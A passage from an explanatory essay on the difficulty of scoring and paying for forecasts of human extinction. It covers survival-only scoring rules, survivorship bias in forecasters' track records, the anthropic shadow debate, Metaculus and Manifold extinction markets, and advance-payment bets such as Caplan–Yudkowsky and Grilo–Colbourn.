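Pruss writes about one person's death, and he doesn't discuss extinction or forecasting prizes. But his proof works just as well if L stands for the survival of humanity. In the AI example, the organiser would ask for the probabilities of all four kinds of world. In 2040 he would delete the extinction column, rescale what is left, and score the resulting 54.8%. The forecaster can then state her real beliefs, including the 60%, without losing anything. (Pruss points out that his proof needs the living to know that they are alive, which fails when they are asleep. A forecaster who is collecting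 her prize in 2040 can be confident on this point.)

The stated probability of extinction, however, doesn't affect the score. Once the organiser has deleted the extinction column, that probability becomes zero, whether the forecaster originally stated 0.1%, 10% or 90%. She has no reason to misstate it, but no reason to think about it either, and a flat fee would give her the same incentive. In *Forward-looking scoring rules*, a post from the same day, Pruss (2026) noted more generally that scoring updated beliefs can't distinguish between two people who disagree about what they will learn but would agree once they had learned it.

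In that earlier post, Pruss also adds up a person's scores over a fixed lifespan, starting with the score of her present beliefs before any update. The total is strictly proper if s is, because it includes the present score. The same would hold for beliefs about extinction, since how close a belief is to the truth today doesn't depend on whether anyone later finds out. A forecaster who cares about accuracy for its own sake therefore has a reason to believe what the evidence supports. An organiser can't add to that reason with a prize, because he would have to know the outcome to calculate the prize.

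### Two repairs from economics

Economists have also repaired the weighted logarithmic score directly. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, proposed two replacements that let an evaluator concentrate on a region of outcomes, such as large financial losses. Let F be the total probability that the forecaster gave to the region, and f(y) the probability or density that she gave to the actual outcome y. With the sign changed so that higher is better, the two scores are:

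- **Conditional likelihood score:** ln(f(y)/F) if the outcome falls in the region, and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Censored likelihood score:** ln f(y) if the outcome falls in the region, and ln(1 − F) if it doesn't.

Both scores are proper and solve the problem they were designed for. When Lerch and colleagues applied them to their simulation, with the top 5% of outcomes as the region, the perfect forecaster again beat the extremist. Under the censored score, the perfect forecaster's average penalty was 0.164 and the extremist's was 2.205.

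When these scores are applied to extinction, the region is survival, so F = 1 − r. The conditional score does not depend on r, so it cannot measure q. If the question asks only about extinction, survival is a single outcome, so f(y) and F are both 1 − r and the score is ln 1 = 0 for every report. On the AI question, the score is ln(0.48/0.876), or ln 0.548, the same as Pruss's rule would give with logarithmic scoring. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, had already proved the general version, in which the evaluator rescales the forecast to the region and then applies any proper rule. They found it remarkable that the evaluator must calculate F to apply the conditional score, although F does not affect which forecasts do best.

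The censored score does depend on r. On a plain question about extinction, it is the same as the ordinary logarithmic rule, so it would elicit q if somebody could pay out after extinction. If nobody could, the best report would again be zero.

Holzmann and Klar also show that the censored score equals the conditional score plus a logarithmic score for whether the outcome fell in the region. If AI arrives and humanity survives, the forecaster in the example gets ln 0.48 = −0.734. Of this, −0.602 is her conditional score on AI and −0.132 is her score for having given survival an 87.6% chance. Only the second part carries information about q, and it rewards honest reporting only if she also gets ln 0.124 = −2.087 in the worlds where humanity dies out.

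*Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (de Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between censored and conditional scores with an example. Jim draws a ball from a vase of six and wins a car if it is silver. The vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue. Jim thinks it holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam thinks it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Pam is closer to the truth overall, but Jim is right about the silver ball, which is all he cares about. Censoring treats orange and blue as one outcome, "not silver", so Jim's forecast scores better on average. The conditional score counts only draws of a silver ball, and uses the probability of silver given that the ball is silver. That probability is 100% under both forecasts, so Jim and Pam tie.

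Censoring works for the vase because somebody sees the ball even when it isn't silver. Medical statisticians rely on something similar when patients leave a study before the event it is tracking. If a patient leaves after five years, the statisticians don't know when the event happened, but they know it hadn't happened by then. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) develops proper scores for such records, and finds that these scores can recover the full distribution only as far as the censored data identify it. A patient who leaves early still has a record in the data, but human extinction would leave no record and nobody to read one, so the available records can be used to score only the forecaster's probabilities given survival.

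## Why do track records favour people who predicted survival?

Survival-only scoring gives forecasters a reason to understate the probability of extinction. But even if they all report exactly what they believe, those who gave extinction a high probability will end up with worse records, because anyone who can look up the records lives in a world where humanity survived.

Suppose that at the start of each year for 20 years, two forecasters state the probability of extinction that year. The pessimist always says 2% and the optimist always says 0.1%. Both are honest, and the pessimist's figure is correct. An organiser scores each year separately with the logarithmic rule.

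In a year that humanity survives, the pessimist scores ln 0.98 = −0.0202 and the optimist scores ln 0.999 = −0.0010, so the optimist gains 0.0192 on her. After 20 such years he leads by 0.38. If humanity died out, the pessimist would score ln 0.02 = −3.91 that year and the optimist ln 0.001 = −6.91, so she would gain 3.00 on him. Her expected gain in each year that humanity is still there to begin is therefore

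0.02 × 3.00 − 0.98 × 0.0192 = 0.041

Over the whole period, the possible results are:

| | Probability | Who leads | Lead in log points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 20 years | 67% | Optimist | 0.38 |
| Humanity dies out during the 20 years | 33% | Pessimist | 2.63 to 3.00 |
| Average over all worlds | | Pessimist | 0.68 |

Only people in the first row can read the scores, so nobody ever sees the pessimist rewarded for the risk she predicted. If the two had been forecasting rain in a desert where it rains on one day in fifty, a single wet day would have made up for 156 dry ones, and the pessimist, as the better forecaster, would soon have been ahead.

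### Leaderboards and weighted averages

A leaderboard ranks forecasters but may not show how little a lead means. The optimist leads by 0.019 after one year. Anyone who then trusts only the top forecaster will put the yearly risk at 0.1%, a twentieth of the true figure.

Averages weighted by track record change more slowly. One natural method weights each forecaster in proportion to e raised to her total log score. If the two forecasters start with equal weights, the optimist has 59% of the weight after 20 years, and the average forecast falls from 1.05% to 0.87%.

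Forecasters also answer hundreds of questions unrelated to extinction. The optimist's lead of 0.38 equals the lead a forecaster gains on one ordinary question by saying 73% when her rival says 50% and the answer is yes. Suppose the 20 extinction questions sit among 400 ordinary ones, and luck typically moves a forecaster's score on each ordinary question by 0.2 in either direction. Luck then moves her total by about 4, ten times the optimist's lead. If half the field are optimists and half are equally skilled pessimists, the optimists take about 56% of the places in the top 2%, the group from which Good Judgment picks its Superforecasters. Under the quadratic rule, the optimist's lead after 20 years is 0.008, which is too small to notice.

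A few questions about extinction therefore distort a long record only slightly, and a question that resolves in 2100 hasn't yet affected anyone's record. The distortion could be larger if low extinction estimates go together with other habits that score well. For example, a forecaster who generally expects things to stay as they are will do well on most questions about the next few months, and she may apply the same habit to questions about the next century.

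A high rank on a forecasting leaderboard also reflects more than accuracy. Sempere and Lawsen found that at least one of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had done worse per question than the site's average forecast. One of the two researchers, who was in the top 50, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months just by copying the site's median. People who climb such a leaderboard tend to care about points, so they have the most reason to understate the probability of extinction.

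### A gap between two Metaculus forecasts

Metaculus has combined its users' forecasts in two ways. The "community prediction" gives more weight to recent forecasts but ignores track records. The "Metaculus prediction" uses a proprietary formula that gives more weight to users with better records. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Dickens (2025) compared the two on the site's Ragnarök questions, a series about global catastrophes before 2100. He calculated that the community prediction implied a 12.16% chance that the human population would fall by more than 95%, while the Metaculus prediction implied a 3.66% chance.

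The 12.16% may be wrong. A commenter on the post multiplied the community's 35% estimate for a global catastrophe by its 10% estimate that one would kill at least 95% of people, and got 3.5%. If that is the right calculation, there is no gap.

The series doesn't give one consistent answer, partly because different people answer different questions. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), 384 forecasters gave a 30% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would come from AI. On a companion question, Metaculus shows 241 forecasters giving a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, with a range of 13% to 86%. Multiplying these by the commenter's 35% gives 4.7% for AI alone, which is more than his 3.5% for all causes together. (The site's numbers change over time, so some of the inconsistency may come from reading them on different dates.)

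If the gap was real, there are several possible explanations:

- Better forecasters may have had good reasons to be less worried.
- Skill on short questions may go with a tendency to underestimate rare disasters.
- People with high scores may understand the incentive best and shade the most.
- The formula may have lowered several forecasts a little, and multiplication did the rest. If a final figure is the product of two probabilities, lowering each of them from 35% to 19% is enough to take it from about 12% to under 4%.

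The 20-year example can explain very little of the gap. The Ragnarök questions don't resolve until around 2100, so nobody had yet been scored on them. Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates either. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than the average Superforecaster did.

Justifying the weighting requires showing that skill on short-term questions carries over to extinction. Dickens cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast the near future well can also forecast the distant future. Organisers can test accuracy on questions that have already resolved, as a follow-up to the 2022 extinction tournament did, but the results are evidence of skill at forecasting extinction only if that skill carries over.

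### Survival is evidence too

The optimist might reply that he deserves his lead. He gave humanity a 98.0% chance of lasting 20 years, the pessimist gave it 66.8%, and it did last. Under Bayes' rule, its survival multiplies the odds in the optimist's favour by 0.980/0.668, or about 1.47.

A forecaster's total logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole sequence of outcomes, so the gap between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. Here the optimist leads by 0.384, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of e^0.384 = 1.47. Favouring the optimist on this basis is an ordinary use of evidence.

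The update is right on average, even though it misleads the survivors in the dangerous worlds. If 1,000 worlds have a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% and another 1,000 have a yearly risk of 2%, about 980 of the safer worlds and 668 of the more dangerous ones still have people in them after 20 years. Somebody who knows only that her world has survived should raise her probability that it is one of the safer ones from 50% to 59%, which matches the share of surviving worlds that are safer. People in the 668 more dangerous worlds make the same update and become more wrong, but they have no way to know that.

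The evidence is also weak. A reader who was 90% sure of the pessimist's view before the 20 years should still be 86% sure afterwards, and it would take 120 years of survival to favour the optimist by ten to one. Survival is much stronger evidence against extreme claims. If a third forecaster had put the risk at 20% a year, 20 years of survival would favour the optimist over her by 85 to 1. So readers should move towards the optimist's view because of his higher score, but they can't use his first place on the leaderboard to work out how far.

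### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers and scientists doubt that survivors may update in this way. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, point out that observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far, however common cosmic catastrophes are. This suggests that a surviving forecaster was bound to see 20 years without extinction, whether the risk was 0.1% or 2%. The Bayesian factor would then be 1 instead of 1.47, and the optimist's lead would not be evidence for the lower estimate.

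Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, develop the idea for natural disasters such as eruptions and asteroid impacts. In their main example, there is a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in each million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Among the histories that leave people alive after a million years, the share with an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

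The true chance is 5.5 times that, so they conclude that survivors who go by the geological record will underestimate the danger. The factor is larger for deadlier events, and for events nobody could survive they say we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". For example, they reject the argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has come through 4.5 billion years of natural collisions at higher energies.

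Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, not on whether we could have had different evidence. In his view, Ćirković and colleagues overlook that survival itself is evidence of a low eruption rate. Suppose people look back over eleven periods and find one eruption, which wasn't fatal. They compare an eruption chance of 1/2 per period with a chance of 1/11, the frequency they observed.

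- Surviving eleven periods favours 1/11 over 1/2 by about 281 to 1, because frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone.
- Given that they survived, finding one eruption favours 1/2 by about 3.9 to 1, because survivors of a violent planet tend to have had unusually quiet histories.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

The 5.5-fold correction reflects only the second step. Thomas shows that, with a long enough record, the two effects combine to make the observed frequency a good guide to the true rate.

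He supports this with two comparisons. In the first, a man tosses a coin to find out how often it lands heads, while his dog, which sometimes barks at heads, happens to stay silent. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once people have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more from the fact that none were fatal. In the second, a Martian whose own planet is safe studies the Earth's history. She could have found a fatal eruption there, so her evidence has no survivorship bias and she can estimate the rate in the ordinary way. An Earthling with the same history book differs from her only in knowing that he is the Earthling, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about the eruption rate.

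Thomas raises a similar objection to Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who in 2019 estimated the natural extinction rate from humanity's 200,000 years of survival. On the simple calculation, surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this evidence might be weaker if a species needs a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas replies that surviving through that time is itself evidence of low risk, and that including it restores the original result.

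Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the Earth's age. If sterilising catastrophes were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen earlier than ours did. Their method puts the average time between such catastrophes at 2.5 billion years or more, at 95% confidence. When Thomas treats survival as evidence, this lower limit rises to 4.5 billion years.

The dispute isn't completely settled, because Thomas relies on a contested view about evidence of who one is. Suppose someone doesn't know which person she is and thinks the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning her identity then supports the smaller world by about ten to one, because each person is a larger share of it. Extinction reduces the number of people who ever live, so a theorist who starts from this kind of ignorance may give early extinction more weight than its physical chance warrants.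 Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chances shouldn't depend on such a strange starting point, but he expects others to disagree.

The two forecasters are in a simpler position than someone studying ancient eruptions, because they were alive when the 20 years began and could say in advance how likely they were to reach the end. The pessimist gave herself a 33% chance of dying, so when she finds herself alive, she has learned something, and it would be odd for her to ignore it. The factor of 1.47 is therefore hard to dispute in their case, even for someone who thinks the anthropic shadow hides part of the geological record.

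### What money and ordinary questions can correct

In a market, the optimist also ends up with more money if no disaster happens. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist can bet on a disaster that would leave enough people and institutions for bets to pay out. Each year for 20 years, they can buy or sell, for one cent, a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens that year. Each starts with $1,000 and bets the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common rule for making money grow. After 20 years without a disaster, the pessimist has $816 and the optimist has $1,198. The ratio is again 1.47. A disaster in the following year would double the pessimist's money and take 90% of the optimist's.

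Stuart Armstrong argues in *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* that traders who greatly overestimate an existential risk therefore gradually lose their money, while traders who underestimate it lose nothing until the disaster happens, and even then only if somebody honours the contracts. Because of this asymmetry, a long profitable run is weak evidence about whether a trader has underestimated the risk. The asymmetry doesn't show that market estimates are too low, since traders who lose money on high estimates may really be wrong. Armstrong suggests betting on near misses instead, which happen more often and leave everyone alive.

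Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, worry about the opposite error, overestimating the risk. They imagine one forecaster who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. The first may have the better record on everyday events and still overestimate rare disasters by a factor of thousands, because such overestimates barely affect a score.

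Narayanan and Kapoor show how hard such an error is to detect by comparing two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, yet Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for logarithmic scoring to have a 95% chance of showing this, and about a trillion for Brier's rule. G's floor affects only one question in a hundred, and even there it worsens G's score very little on average, so chance differences in scores on the other questions obscure the effect.

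These numbers apply only if F and G answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, because they get identical scores whenever the true probability is above 1%. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, including about 1,000 on events with a probability below 1%. That total is a thousand times smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, but still far more questions than any person answers.

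Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that published estimates of AI risk are probably too high. People who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting, and ordinary track records won't reveal it if they exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor add that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range, because the logarithmic rule penalises a mistaken forecast of zero so heavily.

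That last argument works for a large earthquake but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the penalty. If the true annual risk is one in a million, a forecaster who says 1% scores about 0.01 log points a year worse than an accurate forecaster, a loss that luck on other questions easily hides. If the true risk is 1%, a forecaster who says one in a million scores about 0.01 log points better than an accurate forecaster in every year that people survive to score the forecasts.

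## Do forecasters on real platforms report zero?

Most forecasters on Metaculus report a probability of extinction above the site's minimum. In October 2025, the median forecast on jzima's question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* was 1%, ten times the minimum of 0.1%. About 1,800 people had answered.

Older figures show that opinions vary widely around this median. *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), a correction to a collection of risk estimates, lists a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for July 2019, and a mean of 7% around 2021. If half the forecasts are at 1% or less and the mean is 8%, the other half must average at least 15%.

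Forecasts were similar on a question with a much earlier deadline. Metaculus plans to resolve *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) in January 2036. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. In October 2024, the median forecast was 1% and the mean was 13.2% among 70 forecasters, so the upper half averaged at least 25%. A year later, the median was 2% among 142 forecasters.

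### Jokes, points and lifespans

If humanity survives, an extinction forecast of 0.1% held for the question's full duration would earn 99.9 points on Metaculus's Baseline scale, 1% would earn 98.6, and 10% would earn 84.8. A user who believes the probability is 10% can therefore gain 15 points by reporting the minimum, 0.1%. That gain is slightly more than the average score on a yes-or-no question, which Metaculus put at 13 in November 2023.

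Users noticed this. One half-jokingly recommended the lowest possible forecast, reasoning that it would earn the most points if humanity survived and that nobody would care about the result if it didn't.

Two very active users later disagreed about whether such remarks were serious. One had seen people joke about forecasting low on extinction questions and hoped that they didn't mean it. The other thought that several of them did, and that they cared more about feeling smart for gaming the system than about the harm an inaccurate forecast might do. After reading this, a third person, who had been collecting estimates of existential risk, decided to put less weight on the Metaculus figures.

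Another commenter replied that the supposed strategy makes little sense for a question about 2100. By then the user will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will have closed, or the points will have stopped mattering to the user. Even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh such a remote reward. Someone else put rough numbers on this:

- a 6% chance that Metaculus still exists in 2100
- a 1% chance that the user is still alive
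- a 15% chance that the user still cares, if both of those hold.

Multiplying these gives a chance of about 1 in 11,000 that the points will ever matter, so the 15 points are worth about 0.0014 points today. Another commenter thought the estimated chance of being alive was too low, but even a tenfold increase would raise the reward to only about 0.014 points.

Metaculus averages scores over time, which further weakens the incentive to report the minimum. The question runs for about 82 years, from November 2017 to January 2100, and each day counts equally. A user who reports her true belief of 10% for one year and the minimum for the rest gives up only about 0.18 points, even if she is alive when the question resolves.

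The reply is convincing about points in 2100, but it doesn't cover every motive the users described. Someone who enjoys outwitting the scoring system can have that enjoyment on the day she enters her forecast. And if the points are worthless, they don't reward honesty or careful research either. The forecast then depends on what users believe, how much effort they want to make, and how much they mind giving a false answer.

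The commenter who replied also conceded that the incentive might influence forecasts on questions with shorter deadlines. If a user answering will_aldred's question thinks there is an even chance she will still care about her score in 2036, a point in 2036 is worth about 5,000 times as much to her as a point in 2100. The commenter was unsure whether to discuss the problem publicly, since doing so might give other forecasters the idea or weaken the norm of honest forecasting.

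### Extinction markets on Manifold

Manifold is a site where users create markets on future events and trade in them, mostly with a play currency called mana. A "yes" share pays 1 mana if the event happens, and a "no" share pays 1 mana if it doesn't. If "yes" shares cost 0.07 mana, people read the price as a 7% chance.

On an ordinary extinction market, nobody can collect on a "yes" share, so only buyers of "no" can profit by waiting for the outcome. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an undated post that compares forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus, points out that this is true whether the site uses play money or real money. If traders cared only about the final payment, and waiting cost them nothing, they would push the price to zero.

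Actual prices on Manifold were above zero. In September 2024, one market on whether AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 stood at 7%, and another on the same question, which Manifold is due to cancel in 2027, stood at 12%. Both prices were listed on the page for an unrelated market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* By January 2025 the ordinary market had fallen to 4%, according to Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*, which also listed a market on AI wiping out humanity before 2026 at 1%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives 5% for the ordinary 2030 market and 13% for the one due to be cancelled.

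The two markets cover the same event but pay out differently. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction, created the one with the early cancellation. If people are still alive in 2027, the market resolves as "N/A" and all traders get their mana back. Until then, gains and losses count towards a trader's visible wealth. A trader who buys "yes" at 12% and sells at 20% can therefore show a profit while she is alive, although it is worth less to her if the refund later cancels it.

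The event is the same but the incentive differs, and the price is five to eight percentage points higher where buyers of "no" can't earn anything by waiting. The incentive might explain this gap, but the traders may also differ. People who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to come across his market, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* offers this as another explanation. It adds that his traders might also be better informed.

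The higher price doesn't measure belief in extinction either. Yudkowsky's market closes before the date in question, so no trader will be paid for being right about extinction. Traders can only bet on what other traders will think by 2027. If they all expected the price to stay at 12%, none of them would have a reason to move it, whatever they believed about AI.

### Why a positive price can stand

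Even a trader who is certain that humanity will survive may not bother to buy "no" shares, because her money could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose it is December 2026, she can earn 4% a year, and a real-money market on extinction settles in January 2030. A "no" share will pay her a dollar in about 3.08 years. The most she should pay for it is

1 / 1.04^3.08 = $0.89

At any higher price she does better by leaving her money in the bank. If "yes" costs 11 cents and "no" costs 89, she has no reason to trade, and the market shows an 11% chance of extinction even though she thinks the chance is zero.

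If the discount factor is d, she will let any price up to 1 − d stand. The table shows this limit for other interest rates and settlement dates, again starting from December 2026.

| Interest rate | Settles January 2028 | Settles January 2030 | Settles January 2036 | Settles January 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 76% |
| 4% | 4% | 11% | 30% | 94% |
| 8% | 8% | 21% | 50% | 99.6% |

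*Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Manifold's markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%, and infers that traders see little danger between 2060 and 2150. The prices are weak evidence for that, because traders have little to gain from correcting them. At 4% interest, a "no" share in a market that settles in 2100 is worth less than 6 cents today, so almost any price could persist.

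A trader who gives extinction a 10% chance will also pay up to 89 cents if she treats extinction as cancelling the bet. If she would otherwise spend the money before 2030, buying costs her something even in worlds that end in extinction. She will then pay only 80 cents, which is too little to push the market's price for extinction below 20%. The price can then depend on what she believes, but it also depends on her plans for the money, which other people can't see.

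The interest rate explains why buyers of "no" don't push the price below 11%, but not why anybody wants to hold "yes" shares. If their owners thought them worthless, they would sell them for whatever they could get, and the price would fall.

Some people may buy "yes" to express an opinion. A commenter on *AI doom markets*, a post that advertises a set of Manifold markets, called such markets "mana-weighted polls". A user who is worried about AI can raise the price by spending mana, the site's play money, and users who spend more have more influence on the price. Others may buy in the hope of selling at a higher price after alarming news. They need only believe that other people will become more worried.

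#### Loans

Prices on Manifold were well below the lower limit implied by a 4% interest rate. For a market settling in January 2030, that limit was about 19% in September 2024 and 18% in January 2025, but the actual prices were 7% and 4%. Somebody who bought "no" at those prices would have earned only 1.4% and 0.8% a year. Mana doesn't earn bank interest, but traders can often earn more on other Manifold markets, so it is surprising that they pushed the price so low.

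Loans may be part of the explanation. Manifold has at times automatically lent traders back part of their stake without interest. Suppose a trader buys "no" at 94 cents and immediately gets half of that back as a loan, so that she has tied up only 47 cents. When the market settles, she receives a dollar, repays 47 cents and keeps 53 cents, which is what her 47 cents would have grown to at 4% interest since December 2026. The loan lowers the limit from 11% to 6%. If the site lends back 80% of the stake, the limit falls to 2.5%.

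Loans can also help pessimists. The creator of one long-dated Manifold market pointed out that a trader who knew the world would end before 2030 could borrow freely to bet on later events, since she would never have to repay. The loans would give her more mana to trade with today, but a "yes" share on extinction still wouldn't pay out.

A fall from 7% to 4% could therefore mean that traders became less worried about AI, but it could also mean that borrowing became easier, the settlement date came closer, or a few worried users sold their shares.

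#### Prices that contradict each other

Traders in ordinary markets can profit by correcting inconsistent prices, but this incentive is weak in extinction markets. At one point, Manifold's markets put a lower probability on human extinction from any cause before 2030 than on AI wiping out humanity before 2030, although the first event includes the second.

Suppose the price were 5% for the broader event and 7% for the narrower one. In an ordinary market, a trader could buy "yes" on the broader event for 5 cents and "no" on the narrower one for 93 cents. At least one of the two shares must pay a dollar, so she would make a sure profit of at least 2 cents, and her trades would close the gap between the prices. If the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to collect on the "yes" share. She would do better to buy only the "no" share, and even that isn't worth 93 cents to her if she could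 earn 4% interest elsewhere. Nobody can profit by buying "yes" shares at 5 cents and holding them to the end, so that strategy gives traders no reason to raise the price.

Some contradictions arise simply because a market has few traders. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found that Manifold gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, but a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000, which must be at least as likely. Plenty of people would survive either disaster to collect their winnings, but each market had fewer than 15 traders.

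### Low beliefs or lowered reports?

The low reports on Metaculus could come from people who honestly think extinction is very unlikely, or from people who think it is more likely but report a lower number because of the scoring incentive. The published figures fit both explanations.

For example, suppose that a quarter of the reports are at the minimum, half are at 1% or less, and a quarter are at 8% or more. If everybody is honest, the typical belief is 1%. But if a quarter of the users enter the minimum whatever they believe and the rest are honest, then a third of the honest forecasts are at 1% or less and a third are at 8% or more. If the honest forecasts are spread symmetrically on a logarithmic scale, their median is midway between 1% and 8% on that scale, at √(1 × 8), or about 2.8%. The site would show the same figures in both cases, although the typical belief is almost three times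 as high in the second.

Other Metaculus questions provide a partial check on the direct forecast. The site's forecasts imply about a 4.7% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill at least 95% of people by 2100. On another question, 44 forecasters gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of its population falling below 400 million, about 5% of today's. Multiplying these gives 1.0%, the same as the direct forecast.

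This suggests that users don't lower their forecasts much more on the direct question than on the others, but it doesn't rule out that they lower both. The 22% also concerns extinction, so forecasters have the same incentive to understate it. If they believed 60% instead, the product would be 2.8%. The 22% covers every kind of disaster, while an AI that had killed 95% of people might be especially likely to kill the rest.

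Comparing extinction questions with different deadlines doesn't settle the matter either. Forecasters who care about points should lower their reports more for 2036 than for 2100. In October 2025, however, the median was 2% on will_aldred's question and 1% on jzima's. But will_aldred's question assumes that AGI arrives, which may make extinction seem more likely, and different people answered it. Forecasts on similar questions can differ widely. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, and a 7% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

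Comparing groups of people has the same problem. In the 2022 extinction tournament, the median Superforecaster put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 1% and the median expert put it at 6%, so a forecast of 1% isn't by itself a sign that people are trying to raise their scores.

A randomised experiment could isolate the effect of the incentive. An organiser could ask people for the probability of extinction within five years, paying a randomly chosen half a flat fee and the rest a prize at the end of the five years that depended on their logarithmic score. Average beliefs should be about the same in both groups, so if the prize group typically reported a lower probability, the difference would show how much the prize had lowered their reports.

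The experiment would have to be fairly large because people disagree widely about extinction. If the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.1% to 8%, the organiser would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the prize halved the typical report. If the prize lowered the typical report by only a fifth, the same chance would require about 3,300 people per group.

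## Can the pessimist be paid before the outcome is known?

An organiser can avoid the incentive to report zero by paying the pessimist while she can still spend the money. In an advance-payment bet, the optimist pays the pessimist a sum A now, and she repays him a larger sum B on an agreed date if humanity still exists. If humanity dies out first, she keeps A. The economist Bryan Caplan has made two bets of this kind and describes the method in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026).

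### The break-even belief

To the pessimist, the bet is worth

value today = A − (1 − q) × d × B

She gets A in every world, so it counts in full. She repays B only if humanity survives, which she thinks has probability 1 − q, and each unit of money at that date is worth d to her today. The bet is worth exactly nothing to her when

q = 1 − A/(Bd)

This is the pessimist's break-even belief, and she gains from the bet if her belief is higher. The optimist is on the other side of the same payments, so he gains if his belief is lower than the break-even belief calculated with his own d.

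Suppose the optimist pays the pessimist $100 now, she repays him $125 in a year if humanity survives, and neither discounts money over so short a time. The bet breaks even at a 20% probability of extinction within the year. If she believes the probability is 30% and he believes it is 1%, both are glad to bet, because she expects to repay $87.50 and he expects to get back $123.75.

Unlike in survival-only scoring, 1 − q multiplies B but not A, so whether she should accept depends on what she believes.

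### Three bets

In January 2017, Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the terms, the world hasn't ended as long as any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface.

Because the repayment rises with prices, the discount factor d should use the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). At 2% a year for 13 years, d is 1/1.02^13, or 0.773, and the break-even belief is 1 − 100/(200 × 0.773), or about 35%. The break-even belief would be 50% at zero interest and about 6% at 5% interest. At 5.5%, $100 doubles in 13 years without any bet, so the break-even belief falls to zero. This is why Caplan described the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

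The bet is not good evidence that Yudkowsky believed 35% or 50%, because he stressed in the comments that it didn't necessarily reflect a strong view of his own. He explained that he had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars while Caplan kept winning his, and that he wanted to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the world's survival.

The largest of the three bets was made in 2024. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over existential risk work, gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. In return, Greg Colbourn, who supports PauseAI, promised €20,000, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. The money will go to Grilo or to an organisation he chooses. Grilo put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn thought he had about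 an even chance of never having to pay.

In 2026 Colbourn also made a bet with Caplan on Yudkowsky's terms, but for a larger sum and over a much shorter time. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. As of October 2026, none of the three bets has reached its deadline.

| Bet | Paid in advance | Owed on survival | Deadline | Break-even belief at 0% real interest | At 2% | At 5% |
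|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo–Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan–Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | 50% | 46% | 40% |

Each optimist doubles his money if humanity survives, but Yudkowsky is in effect borrowing at 5.5% a year above inflation and Colbourn at about 20%. The loan terms therefore explain much less of Colbourn's willingness to bet. Caplan thinks the later bet is a much better deal for him, though he adds that pessimists should think his chance of losing is higher in 2026 than it was in 2017, because AI has developed faster than most people expected.

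### From one bet to a number

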